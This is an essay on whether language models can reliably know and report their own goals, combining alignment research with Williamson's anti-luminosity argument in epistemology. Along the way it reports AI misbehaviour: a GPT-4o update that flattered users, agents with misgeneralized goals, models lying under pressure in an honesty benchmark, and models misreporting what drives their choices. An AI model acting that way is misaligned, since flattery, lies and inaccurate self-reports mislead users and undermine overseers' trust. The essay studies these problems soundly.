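# Whether a Model Can Reliably Know and Report Its Own Goals

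## What would it mean for a model to know its own goals?

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. People ask such models what they are trying to do, how sure they are, and what they intend to do next, and the models' answers are called self-reports. How reliable these reports are is partly a question for experiments and partly one for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Timothy Williamson, who works in epistemology, has argued that a thinker can be in almost any state without being able to know it.

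Suppose a user asks a chat assistant trained to be helpful whether it puts pleasing people above being accurate, and it answers that accuracy comes first. That answer could be true, true only by luck, mistaken or a lie, and the wording would be the same in each case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model came to behave in ways nobody had intended.

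### How training can leave a goal nobody wrote down

A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In the first stage of training, a program gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune the network. OpenAI starts by training it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the weights are adjusted to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour.

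Nobody writes a goal into the network. Developers choose the signals, and training changes the weights in whatever way raises the ratings. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (roughly, agreeing or flattering when the situation calls for something else). The model did well on standard tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy.

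*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found it too simple to say that people like flattery and training passes that preference on to models. The researchers took three datasets in which people had judged which response was better, and compared how far the preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But the researchers add that such data may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. As long as users are mostly right, agreeing with the user and saying what is true lead to much the same answers, so the ratings do little to distinguish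 them.

A video game shows the same ambiguity more clearly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward matched the intended goal. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent learned to "go to the end of the level", which worked just as well until the coin was placed elsewhere. An agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) learned to visit spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties. For more capable systems, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists different motivations that would all earn top scores in the same training.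 A model might seek reward itself, have a long-term aim that first requires it to be deployed, or have a collection of drives that each work in a particular setting. On this account, the reward alone does not determine which of these motivations a model ends up with.

### Four things called a goal

"The model's goal" can mean several things. One is the objective that training rewards, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the base objective. The paper uses evolution to show how far a product of selection can depart from this objective. To a first approximation, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans sometimes decide not to have children.

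A model's goal can also mean the tendency that shows in its behaviour, such as running to the end of the level. This is the aim an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A tendency becomes interesting when it helps predict what the system will do in conditions nobody has yet observed.

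In a third sense, a goal is something inside the network that represents an aim and drives behaviour towards it. People who say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm don't suppose that it contains any such thing. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for one in a model that was writing code in several steps. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encoded the next step before the model began it. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in the new language. This is good evidence that the output causes the behaviour rather than just correlating with it. However, cutting these 122 heads off from the task text did little harm, and performance dropped sharply only when the researchers cut off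 250. The main experiments also concern steps that the prompt spells out. A standing preference for pleasing users, which no prompt mentions, could be much harder to find.

The last kind of goal is the one the model states. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), fairly small models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs with different efficacy and safety, and named the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model, fitted to earlier choices, predicted new choices correctly 80% of the time, but the attribute it identified as the driver matched the one the language model named in only 61% of cases. In 314 cases of mismatch, Freedman and Toni deleted one attribute or the other from the prompt. Deleting the statistical driver changed the choice 59% of the time, and deleting the stated attribute changed it 36% of the time. The stated attribute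 therefore affected some choices, but fewer than the statistical driver did. Because of a similar concern, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures what models prefer by making them perform the tasks they choose.

The assistant's self-report is meant to describe what the model's behaviour is in fact organised to bring about, and from here on "goal" without further qualification means that. If the assistant described the rewarded objective instead, it would be describing the company's training, which the company could do better itself. Someone who asks whether the assistant puts pleasing people first wants to know what it will do when pleasing them conflicts with accuracy. Past behaviour is evidence of the goal, and an internal representation, where one exists, may be what organises the behaviour. Identifying the goal from outside is hard too. According to *A Behavioural and Representational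 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

### What to demand of a report

At a minimum, a model's report of its goals should be true. But a single true answer is of little use if the model would have given the same answer whatever its goal was, so an evaluator will also want the model's reports to be usually true across many questions and situations.

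Even consistently accurate reports don't show that a model knows its own goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model learned the phrase in training and gives it without inspecting its own architecture. The report lacks what Lindsey calls grounding, which requires a report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Similarly, an assistant that learned to say "accuracy comes first" from its training examples would keep saying so after an update had made it flatter users instead.

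Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also require a causal link, and describe a case that lacks one. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. It was most likely imitating the way human writers talk about their work. The two papers disagree about which kind of causal link counts. Comșa and Shanahan accept a model's estimate of how random its own word choice is as introspection, even if the model makes the estimate by rereading what it has written. Lindsey's definition excludes this because it requires the influence to run inside the network. An evaluator who only wants to learn the goal can accept either route, so "grounded" will refer to both here.

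Grounding does not guarantee truth. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high responds to the temperature perfectly well.

The most demanding requirement is that the report express knowledge. Many philosophers hold that knowledge requires safety, meaning that a belief "that could easily have been false" is not knowledge (Weatherson 2004, *Luminous Margins*). More precisely, the belief must not be false in any sufficiently similar case in which it is held. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining. Unknown to her, a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a film of rain. She would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped, so she does not know that it is raining. The assistant may be in the same position. Suppose it puts accuracy first and believes that it does,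 but a slightly heavier weighting of the thumbs-up signal would have reversed its priorities without changing that belief. Its report that it puts accuracy first would then be true but would not express knowledge.

### Honest error and lying

If the assistant says that it puts accuracy first and this is false, it may be mistaken about itself or it may be lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's beliefs to distinguish the two. A model lies when it says something that differs from what it believes, intending the listener to accept it as true. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. By this definition, a model can lie while saying something true, if its belief is wrong.

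To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the same fact several times in a neutral way and check that the answers agree. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to contradict those answers. Among the leading models of early 2025 whose honesty rates they chart, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest, so accuracy and honesty are separate qualities. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) takes a similar precaution. To rule out ignorance, it counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only when the model answers a neutral question correctly.

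Both methods work best for facts that someone can look up, such as a country's poverty rate. They are harder to apply to goals because the neutral question, "do you put pleasing people first?", is already a request for a self-report. Consistent answers to it may show what the model believes about its goal, but that belief could be wrong even if the model passes every check for lying.

### Luminous conditions and their boundaries

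Could a model always be in a position to know its own goals? Philosophers call a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Having a fever is not luminous, since people can have one without noticing. Feeling cold seems more likely to be luminous, because it seems that anyone who feels cold can know it by paying attention. Williamson argues that even feeling cold is not luminous, because someone who only barely feels cold may not be in a position to know it.

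In a boundary case, a condition holds but would fail in some very similar case. This can happen even when the condition is precisely defined. Srinivasan imagines a condition that holds when someone has at least 100 units of some sensation. If a person has exactly 100, the condition holds, but the smallest decrease would make it fail.

Goals have borderline cases of this kind because they come in degrees. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a motivation as having more or less influence, depending on how much it affects the model's actions and in how many contexts. If "puts pleasing above accuracy" means that the assistant chooses pleasing in more than half of the cases where the two conflict, a model that does so in 50.1% of them meets the description and a nearly identical model at 49.9% does not. Confidence clearly works the same way, since a model can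 be 80.1% confident when the threshold for counting as confident is 80%. This is less obvious for intentions, but the coding experiments hint at it. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared a model's internal encoding of a step while it wrote that step with the encoding just before it began, and on average the two gradually became less similar as the writing went on. Whatever point is chosen as the end of the intention, the moments just before and after it will be very similar.

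The choices that Freedman and Toni studied allow a rough measurement of what happens near such an edge. They code each attribute as −1, 0 or 1 for low, medium or high and fit the equation

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is A's level on attribute i minus B's, and βᵢ is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute. The product βᵢdᵢ is the attribute's contribution, and the driver is the attribute that contributes most to the chosen side. When two contributions are almost equal, a small change in the weights would make a different attribute the driver. In the quarter of cases where the top two were closest, the attribute that the model named differed from the driver 42% of the time. Where they were furthest apart the figure was 11%. Some of the 42% may be the equation's fault, since it too can rank two close contributions wrongly. The 11% is harder to blame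 on closeness, and it suggests that models also misreport what drives them when the matter is fairly clear.

The question of whether a model can reliably know and report its goals can therefore be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, whenever the model has a given goal, it must be in a position to know that it does, which would make having the goal a luminous condition. On the weaker reading, reports may fail in a zone on either side of the boundary between having the goal and lacking it. The question is then how wide that zone is, and whether the model's reports outside it are true and grounded and express knowledge.

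## Why might a thinker be unable to tell which state it is in?

Williamson's argument is against the stronger of these two readings, on which having a goal would be a luminous condition. He first published the argument in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996) and reworked it as a chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2002), adding a longer defence of its appeal to reliability. He thinks philosophers are constantly tempted to suppose that there is some realm where nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought one's own mind was such a realm. Williamson calls such a realm a cognitive home, and he argues that we don't have one.

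Someone who believes in a cognitive home can accept that people make mistakes about it and don't know everything in it. A man might be talked into a false belief about his own pain by a charismatic guru, or he might never have asked himself whether he was in pain. The believer claims only that the man could always correct the mistake or fill the gap. So luminosity requires only that people be in a position to know. People are in a position to know something if it is true and nothing prevents them from knowing it. If they do what they can to settle the question, they will know the answer.

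### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold and gradually warms up until she feels hot at noon. The warming is so slow that she is not aware of any change over a thousandth of a second, even though she pays close attention all morning to how cold or hot she feels. If someone kept asking her whether she felt cold, she would first answer with a firm yes. Her answers would become more hesitant until she said that it was hard to say, and then go from a hesitant no to a firm one.

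Williamson divides the morning into moments one millisecond apart, numbered from 0 at dawn to n at noon. If the morning lasts six hours, n is 21.6 million. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at moment i, then at moment i she knows that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if at moment i she knows that she feels cold, then she feels cold at moment i + 1.
3. Cold at dawn: she feels cold at moment 0.
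4. Not cold at noon: she does not feel cold at moment n.

The last two premises are part of the story. The luminosity premise follows from the claim that feeling cold is a luminous condition. If it is, then whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does, and because she is already doing all she can to settle the question, she knows it. One might doubt that anyone can settle a question in a millisecond. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker deals with this by keeping the number of moments the same and lengthening the time between them, so that her feelings change in small steps and she has time to consider each one.

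She feels cold at moment 0, so by the luminosity premise she knows at moment 0 that she feels cold. By the margin premise, she therefore feels cold at moment 1. Repeating these two steps shows that she feels cold at moment 2, and each further round extends the conclusion by one millisecond. After n rounds, it follows that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the premises must be false.

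Williamson gives up luminosity and shows that the other three premises are then consistent. Suppose she feels cold through moment 1,000 but knows it only through moment 990. The margin premise is true throughout the morning, because whenever she knows that she feels cold, she also feels cold a millisecond later. From moment 991 to moment 1,000, she feels cold without knowing it. The chain of reasoning stops at moment 991, because the margin premise applies only when she knows that she feels cold.

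Weatherson states the conflict more generally. Suppose that whenever a condition holds, people can know that it does, and that they can know this only if it also holds in all very similar cases. Then whenever the condition holds in one case, it also holds in every very similar case. Such a condition could never end gradually, but feeling cold obviously can.

### Why a nearby error matters

Almost everything depends on the margin premise. Berker thinks it counts for little that many people find the premise plausible when they first hear it. It also sounds plausible that a single hair can't make the difference between being bald and not, yet applying that principle a few thousand times leads to absurdity. *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* gives two independent reasons for accepting the premise: knowledge requires safety from error, and our powers of discrimination are limited.

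A true belief is not safe if the same belief is false in a sufficiently similar case, as in the example of the filmed rain. This is why a lucky guess is not knowledge. In one of Berker's examples, a man correctly guesses which number a friend is thinking of. He does not know the number, because he could easily have made the same guess while the friend was thinking of a different one.

It matters how the person came to hold the belief. If I can see that a shop is open, the possibility that I might have heard a false rumour that it was open does not count against my knowledge. Beyond this, nobody has found a general rule for deciding which cases are similar enough, and some philosophers have concluded that epistemology should do without reliability. Williamson replies that historians sensibly ask which of their sources are reliable, and can do so without defining the word. "Reliable" and "know"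 are both vague, and they can be vague in matching ways.

He also explains why reliability matters, using the example of hunters who see a deer disappear behind a rock. To kill it, they have to keep forming true beliefs about its location for several minutes, while it may be moving. If they know that it is behind the rock, they are sensitive to its location in a way that makes them more likely to stay right than if their belief merely happens to be true. Knowledge helps explain later success because it does not depend on everything staying exactly as it was.

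On the cold morning, neighbouring moments can be made as similar as one likes by shortening the interval between them. Williamson accepts that the basis of the woman's belief might change abruptly while her feelings change smoothly. For example, she might suddenly start to infer how she feels instead of attending to it. But he needs only one case without such a switch. If, in that case, she went on believing that she felt cold for a millisecond after she had stopped feeling cold, her belief at the last cold moment would be true but unsafe.

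### What safety leaves out

Safety does not directly imply the margin premise, however. Safety requires only that the woman not falsely believe she feels cold at nearby moments, whereas the margin premise requires that she feel cold at those moments, whatever she believes. Suppose that moment 1,000 is the last at which she feels cold and the last at which she believes she does. At moment 1,001 she neither feels cold nor believes that she does, so that moment does not make her belief at moment 1,000 unsafe.

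Making the safety requirement stricter would be the wrong way to close this gap. Berker imagines someone who looks at a green leaf and believes that she sees a green leaf. The leaf could easily have been brown or already fallen, but then she would not have believed that she was seeing a green leaf. If knowledge required that what she believes be true in every nearby case, she wouldn't know that she sees a green leaf, which is absurd. Weatherson argues for a similar conclusion with a man who correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. That sum is the same in every possible case, so a rule based only on whether the content of the guess stays true would count the guess as safe. It is unsafe because the man is bad at carrying hundreds and could easily have guessed 338.

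The gap affects only one step of the derivation. The argument is simpler if we assume that the feeling and the belief each end at an exact moment, though their boundaries may be vague. If the belief ends before the feeling, there are moments when the woman feels cold without believing it, so she does not know it. If the belief outlasts the feeling, she has a false belief just after the last cold moment, which makes her true belief at the last cold moment unsafe. Luminosity fails in both cases, so it can hold only if the feeling and the belief end together, which Berker sees no reason to rule out. They would have to end together if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold were constitutively linked, though Williamson has a reply that applies safety to degrees of confidence as well as to outright beliefs.

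The obvious way to fill the gap is to assume that if she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it at the next. The margin premise then follows, because if she knows at moment i that she feels cold, she believes it at moment i and therefore at moment i + 1, and safety requires that this later belief be true.

Berker objects that the added premise is the kind that generates a sorites paradox. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, then you can remove grains one at a time until a single grain is left, and it will still be a heap. Similarly, the woman believes at dawn that she feels cold, and if one millisecond never makes a difference to this belief, she still believes it at noon, when in fact she firmly believes that she does not feel cold.

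According to Srinivasan, Jonathan Vogel also regards this premise as a sorites premise. Wong applies the charge to the margin premise itself. He derives it from the claims that whatever someone knows is true and that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next. The second claim is plainly a sorites premise, so Wong rejects the margin premise along with it. But Srinivasan points out that Wong's derivation does not use safety. There may be a better argument for a conclusion even if it can also be derived from a bad premise.

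Williamson had already proposed a test for charges like Wong's. A sorites premise seems true only because a word in it is vague. Once someone stipulates exactly how few hairs make a person bald, the premise is clearly false, because the loss of one particular hair makes the difference. By contrast, if a physiological measurement that the woman has no means of making settled exactly when she counts as feeling cold, the margin premise would become more plausible, because she would be no better than before at telling which side of the line her feelings fall on.

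This is a good reply to Wong, but it does not defend the premise that Berker attacks. If we give "believes" a precise boundary, there is a last moment at which the woman believes that she feels cold, and a millisecond later she no longer believes it. A defence of the margin premise therefore cannot assume that belief always continues.

### The disposition premise

Srinivasan's own defence starts from the fact that safety concerns what could easily have happened as well as what did. Suppose again that the woman's feeling of cold and her belief both end after moment 1,000. If the belief could easily have lasted a little longer, then it ended at the right moment by luck, she could easily have been wrong, and her belief at moment 1,000 is still unsafe.

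Srinivasan turns this into an argument for the margin premise by using a weaker principle about belief. If the woman believes at moment i that she feels cold, then there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which she also believes that she feels cold, but has exactly the feelings of cold that she actually has at moment i + 1. This leaves open what she actually believes at moment i + 1.

Suppose she knows at moment i that she feels cold. Then she also believes it. By Srinivasan's principle, there is a similar possible case in which she has the feelings of moment i + 1 and believes that she feels cold. By the safety requirement, that belief is true, so she does feel cold in that case. Berker makes explicit a further assumption, which seems hard to deny, that whether someone feels cold depends only on what her feelings are like. Her feelings at moment i + 1 are exactly the same as in the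 possible case, so she feels cold at moment i + 1 too, as the margin premise requires.

The reason to believe the principle is the disposition premise, which is the empirical claim that when creatures like us believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it contains a lot. If she is shown a jar of 999 in the same light and at the same distance, she will be disposed to believe the same of that jar, even if she doesn't form the belief. Someone who rejects the premise for the cold morning would have to hold that at the first moment when the woman does not feel cold, she has no disposition at all to believe that she feels cold.

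Someone can be disposed to believe something without there being a nearby case in which they believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Srinivasan accepts that people who know about the illusion may still be disposed to believe that the lines differ, yet be in no danger of believing it because their knowledge suppresses the disposition. She treats such cases as unusual. Nothing obvious would suppress the disposition on the cold morning, when the woman has only her feelings to go on and these have hardly changed.

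Williamson relies on our limited powers of discrimination, but Srinivasan thinks that her disposition premise has two advantages. First, someone who believes in luminosity can deny that our ability to distinguish our own feelings is limited, so it is unwise to start from that claim. Second, people can tell two things apart without being able to classify them correctly. For example, they can hear that French and German sound different without being able to say which one they are listening to. The disposition premise is directly about what the woman believes about her feelings, and it is compatible with many accounts of how she comes to believe it.

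### Does the principle lead to absurdity?

Berker had considered a principle of almost exactly this form and rejected it. At dawn the woman believes that she feels cold. The principle implies that there is a similar case in which she feels very slightly warmer and still believes that she feels cold. If the same is true of that case, there is another in which she feels warmer again. If the series continues long enough, it reaches someone who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun but still believes that she feels cold. Berker doubts that there could be such a person, because her beliefs would conflict too wildly with her experiences.

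In reply, Srinivasan points out that similarity is not transitive. Each case in the series is very similar to the next, but the last is not at all similar to the first. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, illustrates the same pattern for things we cannot tell apart with a row of rods in which nobody can see any difference in length between neighbours, but anyone can see that the first and last differ. The case of the woman who feels extremely hot and thinks she is cold is therefore too remote to affect what anyone knows on an ordinary morning. Srinivasan allows that such a woman could exist, perhaps because of prolonged psychological priming or because she holds a philosophical theory that makes her distrust her own inclinations about how she feels.

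Berker had already accepted that the final case would be very distant, so the disagreement is only about whether it is possible. His doubts are strongest for feelings, where it is tempting to think that an experience and a belief about it cannot differ much. That idea has little appeal for many other conditions. Weatherson thinks that feeling cold may be luminous, but he accepts Williamson's argument for any state that is neither identical to the belief that it exists nor part of what that belief is about, such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness.

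Another critic, Stewart Cohen, finds the argument circular. As Srinivasan reports the objection, we cannot decide whether moment i + 1 is similar enough to moment i without first deciding whether an error at moment i + 1 would prevent the woman from knowing at moment i, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Srinivasan agrees that our judgements about similarity and knowledge depend on each other. A defender of luminosity can therefore resist the argument by denying that the two moments are very similar. That denial seems hard to accept, because the moments are a millisecond apart and the same person is attending in the same way to almost the same feeling.

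### Knowledge without safety

The argument would also lose its main support if knowledge did not require safety. Juan Comesaña, Earl Conee, and Rohrbaugh and Neta (in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*) have all tried to describe people who know something even though they could easily have been wrong.

In Comesaña's example, Andy is hosting a Halloween party at his house, and Judy stands at a crossroads giving guests directions. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Michael appears, Judy will give him the same directions and then call Andy, who will move the party to Adam's house. Comesaña nearly comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind. Judy tells him where the party is, so he seems to know. But if he had worn the disguise, he would have formed the same belief and it would have been false.

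Berker wants to save luminosity, but he rejects this way of doing it. He argues that in each proposed counterexample, either the person doesn't clearly have knowledge or the two cases aren't clearly similar enough. The party example is open to the second objection, since the mistake requires a disguise, a phone call and a change of venue. I find the example harder to dismiss than Berker does, because the disguise was a real possibility until the last minute.

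Even if Comesaña's party example succeeds, it does not make feeling cold luminous. Williamson says that he is not trying to establish a universal law about reliability. He needs only the judgement that, in this case, an error a millisecond later on nearly the same basis would show that the earlier belief was not knowledge. The woman has difficulty judging the very thing her belief is about, whereas Comesaña understands Judy's directions without difficulty and is in danger of error because of an arrangement he knows nothing about.

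### Which conditions are affected

The argument also applies to other conditions that can change gradually. A pain can fade, as can the appearance of a purple patch ahead, and two words that begin as synonyms can slowly come to differ in meaning. Williamson concludes that none of these conditions is luminous. He applies the same reasoning to knowledge, which people can also gain and lose gradually, and so rejects the KK principle, that whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it.

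The argument has exceptions, though Williamson calls them "curiosities". It applies only to conditions that can begin or end gradually while the thinker keeps considering whether they hold. Existing may not be such a condition, because on some views it holds in every case. Entertaining the thought that it is raining is not one either. Anyone who asks herself whether she is entertaining that thought is thereby entertaining it, so she cannot go on asking after the condition has ended.

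Williamson argues that we could not perfectly calibrate an instrument to settle the cases that the woman cannot. Suppose that scientists find a bodily measurement that varies with how cold people feel. To calibrate the instrument, they must know which readings go with feeling cold. These include all the readings at which people are in a position to know that they feel cold, but they must also include some others, or feeling cold would be luminous. Williamson argues that we are not in a position to know which others. His argument leaves open whether someone could find out in another way.

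Some who reject the argument still accept part of its conclusion. The paper *Anti-luminosity* holds that the argument fails to show that feeling cold is not luminous, but offers a separate refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold. That claim is stronger than luminosity because it also requires people who don't feel cold to know that they don't.

Even if this argument is right, the woman knows at dawn that she feels cold. She is freezing, and she also feels cold in every very similar case, so a small change in her feelings or judgement would not make her belief false. Srinivasan restricts her conclusion to boundary cases, which she calls liminal. The four premises imply very little about how common such ignorance is. If moment 1,000 is the last at which the woman feels cold, the margin premise implies that she does not know then that she feels cold, but it allows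 that she knew a millisecond earlier. Whether her ignorance lasts longer depends on how far her beliefs could easily have differed from her feelings.

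## Can a state guarantee that its owner knows about it?

The argument against luminosity works only if there is some risk that the woman's belief that she feels cold will outlast the feeling. There would be no such risk if feeling cold partly consisted in believing that one feels cold. Philosophers call this connection a constitutive link, and it is the strongest defence of luminosity.

### Feelings that are partly beliefs

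Berker needs to assume only a weak link between feeling cold and believing that one does. If someone has considered the question as fully as possible, she will believe that she feels cold only if it is true. The woman considers the question this fully all morning, so she never falsely believes that she feels cold, and no false belief can make her true ones unsafe.

The same conditional undermines Srinivasan's principle about belief. Suppose again that the feeling and the belief both end after moment 1,000. Her principle requires a similar possible case in which the woman has the feelings of moment 1,001 and still believes that she feels cold. But someone with those feelings does not feel cold, so if she is attending just as carefully, Berker's conditional implies that she does not believe that she does. This blocks the argument but does not prove that feeling cold is luminous, because the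 belief could still end before the feeling does. Srinivasan therefore considers a stronger link between feeling and belief, under which someone who has fully considered the matter believes that she feels cold if and only if she feels cold.

Weatherson describes a brain that would provide such a link. Mr Davis is wired so that a single brain state is both his feeling of cold and his belief that he feels cold. When the feeling stops, that belief either disappears or turns into a true belief that he doesn't feel cold, so he has no false belief of this kind in nearby cases. Mr Davis can also have a separate, more flexible belief about how he feels in another part of his brain, and Weatherson accepts that Williamson's argument may well show that this one is not knowledge. Only the flexible kind can enter into complicated thoughts, such as that he feels cold if and only if it is Monday. Any complex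 self-report would therefore have to draw on the less secure kind of belief.

The feeling could be part of the belief rather than identical to it, standing for itself in a thought of the form "I feel this". But if the thought only describes the feeling, it is no longer protected from error, because the description may not fit.

Berker discusses a case from Ernest Sosa in which demons give a man a coherent set of beliefs that clash with almost everything he experiences. The man believes he has a splitting headache when he has none, and believes he is looking at a black lump of coal when his experience is of a white snowball. Berker thinks no such man could exist, which suggests that experiences and beliefs are connected in some way. He admits that this is much weaker than showing that careful reflection rules out every mistake. Srinivasan adds that philosophers often adopt constitutive accounts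 because they want to save luminosity, so the popularity of these accounts is little evidence for luminosity.

The link is less plausible for goals than for feelings. Berker accepts that the temperature outdoors is not luminous, because it would be a lucky accident if someone's belief about it changed exactly when the temperature crossed a threshold. An assistant's goal resembles the temperature in this respect. Whether the assistant puts accuracy first depends on what it does across many conversations, which doesn't seem to include believing that it puts accuracy first. People can also have false beliefs about their own standing attitudes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kate's therapist persuades her that she distrusts her mother, although she actually trusts her.

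### Almost believing something false

Williamson has a second version of the argument, based on degrees of confidence, which is meant to work even if there is a constitutive link. Someone's confidence in a claim, as he uses the term, is how far she relies on it as a premise when deciding what to do, and she counts as believing the claim if she is confident enough. This version has a stricter safety requirement. If someone knows with a certain degree of confidence that a condition holds, it must also hold in every sufficiently similar case in which her confidence is the same or only slightly lower.

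At moment 1,000 the woman is just confident enough to believe that she feels cold. A millisecond later her confidence has slipped below the threshold for belief and she has stopped feeling cold, as the constitutive link implies. She has no false belief, but she is still almost as confident as before that she feels cold, which is now false. By the stricter requirement, she did not know at moment 1,000 that she felt cold. The margin premise follows as long as her confidence falls gradually, as it does in this example. Srinivasan needs only the weaker assumption that a person with the feelings of moment 1,001 could easily have had nearly the same confidence, which she supports by extending her disposition premise from beliefs to degrees of confidence.

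Berker accepts that the woman's confidence falls gradually but rejects the stricter requirement. He imagines measuring feelings of cold in units called freezons. The woman has 50 freezons at dawn and −50 at noon, and her confidence falls in step from 1 to 0. If *f* is her feeling of cold and *c* is her confidence that she feels cold, then

f = 100c − 50

Suppose she believes she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8, and does feel cold when she has more than 30 freezons. The equation gives 30 freezons at a confidence of exactly 0.8, so the belief and the feeling end together. Yet the stricter requirement implies that her last true belief was not knowledge, because a moment later she was almost as confident of something false. Berker calls this charge of unreliability "daft", because her beliefs match her feelings all morning and he does not see how they could be more reliable.

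Srinivasan replies with the example of Henry, who watches empty glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of the glass that is full. He believes that it is at least half full whenever his confidence is at least 50%, so these beliefs are always true. But he is still 20% confident when the glass is only a fifth full, which anyone can see is less than half, and only 80% confident when it is four-fifths full. This makes him a poor judge of glasses, even though his beliefs change at the right point. The woman in Berker's example has the same defect, because she is still 50% confident that she feels cold at 0 freezons, far below the 30 that feeling cold requires.

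Henrietta is a better judge, and so a harder case for the stricter requirement. She watches full glasses drain, and she counts as believing something once she is at least 80% confident of it. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, climbs steeply to 80% at exactly the halfway point, and soon reaches 100%. Srinivasan thinks that when the glass has just become half empty, Henrietta doesn't yet know that it is at least half empty. When it was 49% empty, she was already 79% confident that it was at least half empty, so she had some tendency to act on a false claim. If she had been making several separate decisions that depended on that claim, she would probably have got some of them wrong.

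In Srinivasan's last example, Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns, a real row in front and a fake one behind it. Her threshold for belief is 70% confidence. She is 70% confident that the first row is real and 69% confident that the second is, so she has one true belief and no false ones. Srinivasan finds it odd to say that Mirra knows the first row is real. It is odd, but the low threshold may be part of the reason. Many people would hesitate to credit someone with knowledge at 70% confidence even if there were no fake barns in sight. Henrietta's case is better evidence, because her steep curve makes her look like an expert and the objection still has some force.

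### A jump at the boundary

Srinivasan concedes that the argument would not apply to a thinker whose confidence changed abruptly at the right moment. Suppose that Henrietta's confidence that the glass is at least half empty jumps from zero to 80% exactly when the glass becomes half empty. She is then never nearly as confident of the claim when it is false, so she knows that the glass is at least half empty whenever it is, and the condition is luminous for her. The same would be true of a woman whose confidence that she felt cold dropped suddenly at the moment she stopped feeling cold. Her confidence could vary gradually before and after that moment, provided that the drop was large enough.

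The sharp drop in confidence also has to come at the right place, both in the actual case and in all very similar ones. If it came a little late, the person would firmly believe something false for a short time.

Berker and Srinivasan agree that physical systems rarely jump like this, but they draw opposite conclusions. Berker imagines a light that turns red when a room rises above a certain temperature. No real light changes colour instantly, so if reliability required a jump, no such light would be reliable the whole time. Yet people could sensibly rely on one. In the same way, he says, a person whose confidence fell very steeply but continuously could be reliable enough to know how she felt throughout the morning. He argues that demanding more would mean demanding perfection, which leads to scepticism.

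Srinivasan answers that the requirement does not demand perfection. Even Henry knows that a nearly full glass is at least half full, and the requirement denies him knowledge only near the boundary. This answers the charge of scepticism well, but it doesn't settle whether the light is reliable at the instant it is turning red. The more steeply confidence changes, the less that dispute matters, because the two philosophers disagree about a narrower range of cases.

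Srinivasan holds that the mere possibility of a luminous thinker doesn't threaten her view, because she is asking whether creatures like us are luminous. Whether trained networks ever show such jumps is also an empirical question.

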